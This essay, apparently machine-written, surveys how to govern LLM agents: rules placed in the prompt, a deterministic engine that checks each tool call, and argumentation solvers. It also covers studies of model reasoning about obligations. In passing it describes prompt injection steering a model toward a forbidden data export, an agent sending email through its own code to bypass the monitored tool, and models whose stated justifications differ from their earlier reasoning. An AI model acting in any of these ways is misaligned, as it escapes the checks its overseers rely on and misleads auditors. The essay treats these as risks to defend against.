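Some of this encoding might be unnecessary if the agent could read the rules itself. A language-model agent receives a task in plain English, chooses its next step and carries it out by calling tools, such as a database, an email program or a payment system. The designer can put the rules in the agent's instructions and leave the model to apply them, which works for any rule that people can write down, however vague. The designer can instead place a separate engine between the model and its tools, so that every call must pass a check that the model doesn't control. The engine always returns the same result for the same facts, but someone has to encode the rules for it.

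### Letting the model apply the rules

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, favour having the model apply the rules itself. They compare agents to employees, who comply more reliably with rules they understand than with rules that others impose on them. Before an agent runs, their program looks up the rules that apply and adds them, each with a reason, to the agent's instructions. Some rules cover every agent, while others cover one workflow, one agent or a temporary situation such as a supplier's breakdown. More general rules take precedence over more specific ones. Before any consequential action, the model must check the action against the rules and then proceed, revise it or escalate the decision to a human. The model also records its reasoning.

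They tested this on agents that order stock for a supermarket chain, with ten differently worded runs of each scenario:

| Scenario | Correct response | Correct runs | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve sales data | Proceed | 10 of 10 | 0.4 s |
| Order goods for $45,000 | Escalate | 9 of 10 | 0.7 s |
| Contact an unverified supplier | Choose a verified one | 9 of 10 | 0.9 s |
| Replace a supplier during a disruption | Escalate | 10 of 10 | 0.6 s |

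The agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, taking an average of 0.65 seconds. They escalated 19 of the 20 runs that called for escalation, and no others. In the missed case, the model had the right rules and identified the problem but still made the wrong decision. The workflow's rules require human approval for orders above $10,000, so a program that compared the order amount with that limit would have caught the error.

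Forty runs are too few to establish an error rate. If the true rate were 5% and errors were independent, an agent that took 20 consequential actions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong.

Bandara and colleagues argue that a model can apply the purpose of a rule to cases its author didn't foresee, which a fixed engine can't do. Their evidence is the scenario with the unverified supplier, but the rule in that scenario allows contact only with suppliers in the verified registry, so it covers the case directly. They also didn't run an external engine on the same scenarios, so the experiment can't show which method works better. They recommend adding a deterministic check for applications that can't tolerate variation, and acknowledge that a malicious input might lead the model to treat a forbidden action as permissible.

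The recorded reasoning is useful to an auditor, but a complete record does not guarantee a correct decision, since the records were complete in all 40 runs, including the two with wrong decisions. A model's stated reasons can also differ from its earlier reasoning. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas and compared their reasoning before each verdict with their justification for it. For the eight models whose reasoning was readable, the main type of argument changed in 20% to 42% of the dilemmas. The justifications appealed to consequences more often than the reasoning did. Another language model classified the arguments, so some of the differences may be classification errors. An auditor should still prefer reasoning recorded before the decision, as in Bandara and colleagues' system, to an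 explanation the agent writes afterwards.

### How well models reason about norms

Models have to draw correct conclusions from rules before anyone can rely on them to apply rules. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 640 one-step inferences about obligations and permissions and 480 syllogisms. Some problems agreed with common sense, some contradicted it and some used invented words. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4. GPT-4o got the best results when the prompt included worked examples:

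| GPT-4o's accuracy | No examples | With examples | Told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step inferences | 84% | 97% | 85% |
| Syllogisms | 78% | 92% | 86% |

Inferring permission from obligation was one of GPT-4o's weakest points. In standard deontic logic, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but the model accepted this inference in only 57% of cases without examples and 82% with them. Yet it always accepted the logically equivalent inference that whatever is not permitted is not obligatory.

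The test's wording accounts for part of this failure. In one problem, the answer marked correct is that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". Many people would also reject this inference, because "choose" suggests that one may decline. Ozeki and colleagues also trace many of the errors to how the problems express permission.

One mistake that models made on the syllogisms matters more for compliance. Suppose all first-year students must submit an assignment and Mia is not a first-year student. It doesn't follow that Mia is allowed to skip it, since another rule may require her to submit it, but models often accepted this conclusion. An agent that reasons this way could find that one prohibition doesn't apply and act without checking the others.

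Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that models also rely heavily on words such as "must", "should" and "ought to" when judging whether a sentence expresses an obligation. They took 445 everyday sentences that express no real duty and asked models whether each was deontic (expressed an obligation), with and without such a word added. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1% and 86%. People were less sensitive to these words. On a scale from 0 to 5, adding such a word raised people's average rating of obligation from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

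The question partly explains this, since "must" normally expresses an obligation. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models almost always answered no for the everyday sentences, with or without the added word. The other models still showed the bias. Giving the models four labelled examples and asking them to reason reduced the average rate of false obligations from 88% to 28%, while they still recognised 95% of real ones. In 110 further stories about someone unable to fulfil a duty, the added words had no consistent effect on the models' answers about whether the duty still held.

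Recognising the word "must" doesn't help an agent determine who is imposing a duty, which is the harder problem. For example, an email may contain the sentence "You must forward this file", but the sender may have no authority over the agent.

The models in both studies date from 2024. Newer tests still find errors, although they also predate the models released in late 2026. *DeonticBench* (2026) contains 6,232 tasks on reasoning about statutes and policies. All eleven models struggled on its hard subsets, and more reasoning effort didn't consistently help. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classic psychological test in which the reasoner picks the cases that could reveal a violation. In one problem, a guard must unlock a door if it is sunny, and the four cases are "sunny", "rainy", "guard unlocking the door" and "guard leaving". The right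 choices are "sunny" and "guard leaving". Three of nine open-weight models chose them, and another three chose "sunny" and "guard unlocking the door", checking for compliance instead of violations. The paper presents this problem as an example of errors, so it doesn't show how often they occur.

Models also write about obligations differently from people. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that eleven models, when giving advice, used words of obligation 23% to 66% as often as human advisers. This concerns their wording rather than judgement, but it could matter when one agent passes instructions to another. If the first agent softens "you must not export this" into a suggestion, the second may not treat it as a rule.

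Better reasoning would reduce these errors but would not enforce the norms. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that a prompt makes a violation less likely but cannot stop the agent from acting.

### A rule engine at the tool call

AgenticRei, a prototype that Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe, does the checking outside the model. It handles each tool call, or message to another agent, as follows:

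1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It extracts who is acting, the action and the resource, for example (agent 7, export, customer records). It also collects any credentials and discards those from issuers that the policy doesn't trust.
3. It queries a database of permissions, prohibitions and obligations. The answer is PERMIT, PROHIBIT or DEFAULT-DENY, which applies when no rule permits the action or the engine fails.
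4. It runs the tool or refuses the call, and attaches any duties that follow from a permitted action.
5. It logs the decision, the rule that matched and the version of the policy in force.

The call is already in a structured format, so the engine doesn't have to interpret free text at this stage, unlike GRACE's therapy assistant, which looks for signs of harm in a patient's message.

In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, a company prohibits agents from exporting regulated datasets. A second rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from the company's compliance authority. Both rules apply to an agent with that credential, so the policy contains a third statement that the permission takes priority. Working through the rules gives these verdicts:

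| Dataset | Credential | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated | None | PROHIBIT |
| Regulated | From another issuer | PROHIBIT |
| Regulated | From the compliance authority | PERMIT |
| Unregulated | Any or none | DEFAULT-DENY |

The last row is probably not what the company wants. Neither the prohibition nor the permission covers unregulated data, so the engine refuses the export until someone adds another rule. This mistake is inconvenient but safe. A more dangerous gap is that the condition checks only who issued the credential, so a waiver for one dataset would allow the export of every other regulated dataset to any recipient. The rule needs to name the dataset and the recipient as well.

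AgenticRei can also reason about categories. If a paediatric cancer record is a type of health record, and a health record is a type of protected health information, one ban on reading protected health information covers all three. Ordinary policy engines need a separate condition for each type, or a list that someone keeps up to date.

Joshi and colleagues mainly criticize widely used policy engines, such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar, for only allowing or denying actions. AgenticRei can also attach a duty to a permission. For example, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the chief information security officer. The engine registers the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it. Another kind of rule, called a dispensation, releases an agent from a duty. For example, an agent may be excused from reporting a payment when the other party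 is legally exempt.

The engine can guarantee that it issues the duty but not that the agent carries it out. The policy in the published example permits installing software but has no rule that permits sending the notification. Under the default of refusing whatever no rule permits, the engine would block the required notification if the agent sent it through an intercepted tool. The policy omits the step from obligation to permission, which GPT-4o also often missed. The designer can fix this by adding, for every duty, a permission to carry it out.

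In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with the 650 milliseconds that Bandara and colleagues' method added. However, the prototype only simulates credential verification by matching the issuer's name. It doesn't check a cryptographic signature, so it couldn't detect a forged credential. Joshi and colleagues are still connecting the prototype to production agent systems, and they support their claims with worked policies and timings rather than tests on real agents.

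Even so, this design has a clear advantage against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. If the attacker persuades the model to attempt a forbidden export, the engine will still refuse it, whereas persuading the model is enough to defeat Bandara and colleagues' method.

### Changing a verdict by adding an argument

When AgenticRei refuses an employee's export, the employee can find out which rule matched. To dispute the refusal, the employee has to ask someone to change the policy or issue a credential, because the engine cannot take new reasons into account. Argumentation allows new reasons to be considered. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model generate the arguments and a separate solver determine which are acceptable. Each argument would link to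 the text it came from.

In their example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition well. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, which attacks the second reason. The solver recalculates the whole graph and may now recommend avoiding the drug. If genetic test results showed that the risk didn't apply to this patient, the physician could add them as an attack on the contraindication, and the second reason would hold again. A ranked rule could produce the same recommendations, but someone would have to write it before the patient arrived.

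Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system of this kind for judging whether claims are true. The model generates arguments for and against a claim, then arguments about those arguments, forming a tree. Each argument has a starting score between 0 and 1, and a formula combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. According to *MArgE* (2025), the system accepts the claim if this strength is at least 0.5. *MArgE* extends the method to trees whose arguments come from several models.

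One common formula, called DF-QuAD, works in two steps. For each argument, it first calculates

E = product of (1 − strength) over attackers − product of (1 − strength) over supporters,

where a product with no members equals 1. An argument with starting score b then has strength b + (1 − b)E if E is positive and b + bE if E is negative.

Suppose the claim that an agent may export a dataset has a starting score of 0.3. One argument, that the recipient is the company's auditor, supports the claim and has a score of 0.6. Then E = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the claim's strength is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, so the system accepts it. An employee then objects that the auditor's contract has expired, and this objection has a score of 0.9. It lowers the supporting argument's score to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06 and the claim's strength to about 0.34, so the system rejects the export.

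If the claim had started at 0.5, the same objection would have lowered it only from 0.80 to 0.53, and the system would still have accepted it, although its only supporting argument had lost almost all its strength. The system would also accept a claim with no arguments at all. Starting at 0.5 may be reasonable for an open question of fact, but an agent's permission to act should start lower, so that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the action. Freedman and colleagues compared their system with other techniques on claims of fact, not on permissions.

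Users can also contest how much an argument matters. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) give each attack and supporting link a weight between 0 and 1 and ask which weights would have to change for a claim to reach a chosen strength. Their algorithm calculates how sensitive the claim's strength is to each weight and adjusts the weights step by step. On artificial graphs modelled on recommender systems and neural networks, it reached the chosen strengths effectively and scaled to large graphs.

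This is helpful for film recommendations, where the user's preferences are the right standard, but it is riskier for norms. In the example with the starting score of 0.3, reducing the weight of the objection about the expired contract from 1 to 0.58 gets the export accepted again. An employee who wants the export could use the algorithm to find that number. For compliance, users should be able to add reasons and correct facts, but only the authority responsible for a norm should be able to change its weights. This would also keep the agent from using its own arguments to escape a restriction.

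### What the guarantees depend on

Both the rule engine and the argumentation solver are deterministic, so they guarantee that a verdict follows from their inputs. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* stresses that guarantees from formal argumentation depend on accurate and complete arguments. A rule engine's guarantees likewise depend on accurate and complete facts. If agents may read meeting notes and someone has labelled a file of patient records as meeting notes, AgenticRei will permit an agent to read the file. Refusing by default does not prevent this, because it only blocks actions that have not been permitted.

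*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies violations that depend on facts the model can't see. For example, an agent might share a client's file with a colleague who is allowed to use the file system but has just joined a team that works for the client's competitor. Nothing in the file or the request reveals the problem. The paper's benchmark covers eight categories of violation, each paired with harmless cases. Current agents avoided some violations, committed others and also failed some of the harmless cases. An outside engine has an advantage here because it can be connected to staff and client records that a company wouldn't give the model, but someone has to make that connection and keep the records current.

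Checking each call separately can also miss violations that arise from a combination of permitted calls. Suppose a policy permits an agent to read regulated customer data and to email reports, but bans exporting regulated datasets. The agent copies the customer data into a report and emails it to someone outside the company. AgenticRei evaluates the email as (agent, email, report) and permits it unless something has labelled the report as regulated.

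Kaptein and colleagues therefore propose rules that take the whole sequence of steps into account. Their policy function takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. In the example, its input would include the fact that the agent had read regulated data before it tried to send the email. Two agents can also combine information that neither may hold alone, so the engine has to track both. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments. It also still requires intercepting every action, since an agent that can write code might send email through its own program and bypass the tool that the engine monitors.

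An engine that receives wrong facts 5% of the time could make as many mistakes as the model in Bandara and colleagues' test. But its mistakes are easier to deal with, because the same input always produces the same error, and correcting one label or rule fixes every later case. The engine is therefore the better choice for the final decision on spending limits, credentials and access to data. The model can still reason about the rules first, and may detect suspicious requests that no rule covers. Its mistakes matter less in this role because it can't overrule the engine's refusals.

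Argumentation helps correct wrong inputs only if someone notices them. A language model may leave out the decisive objection, and Vasileiou and colleagues cite evidence that models that do well at individual steps of building an argument do worse when they have to chain the steps together. The physician in their example has to know about the contraindication before adding it. Vasileiou and colleagues also ask whether checking and correcting a system's arguments might take people longer than making the decision themselves, which nobody can answer from accuracy tests alone. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls an hour, people won't have time to check most of them this way, so the operator has to choose which decisions a person will examine.
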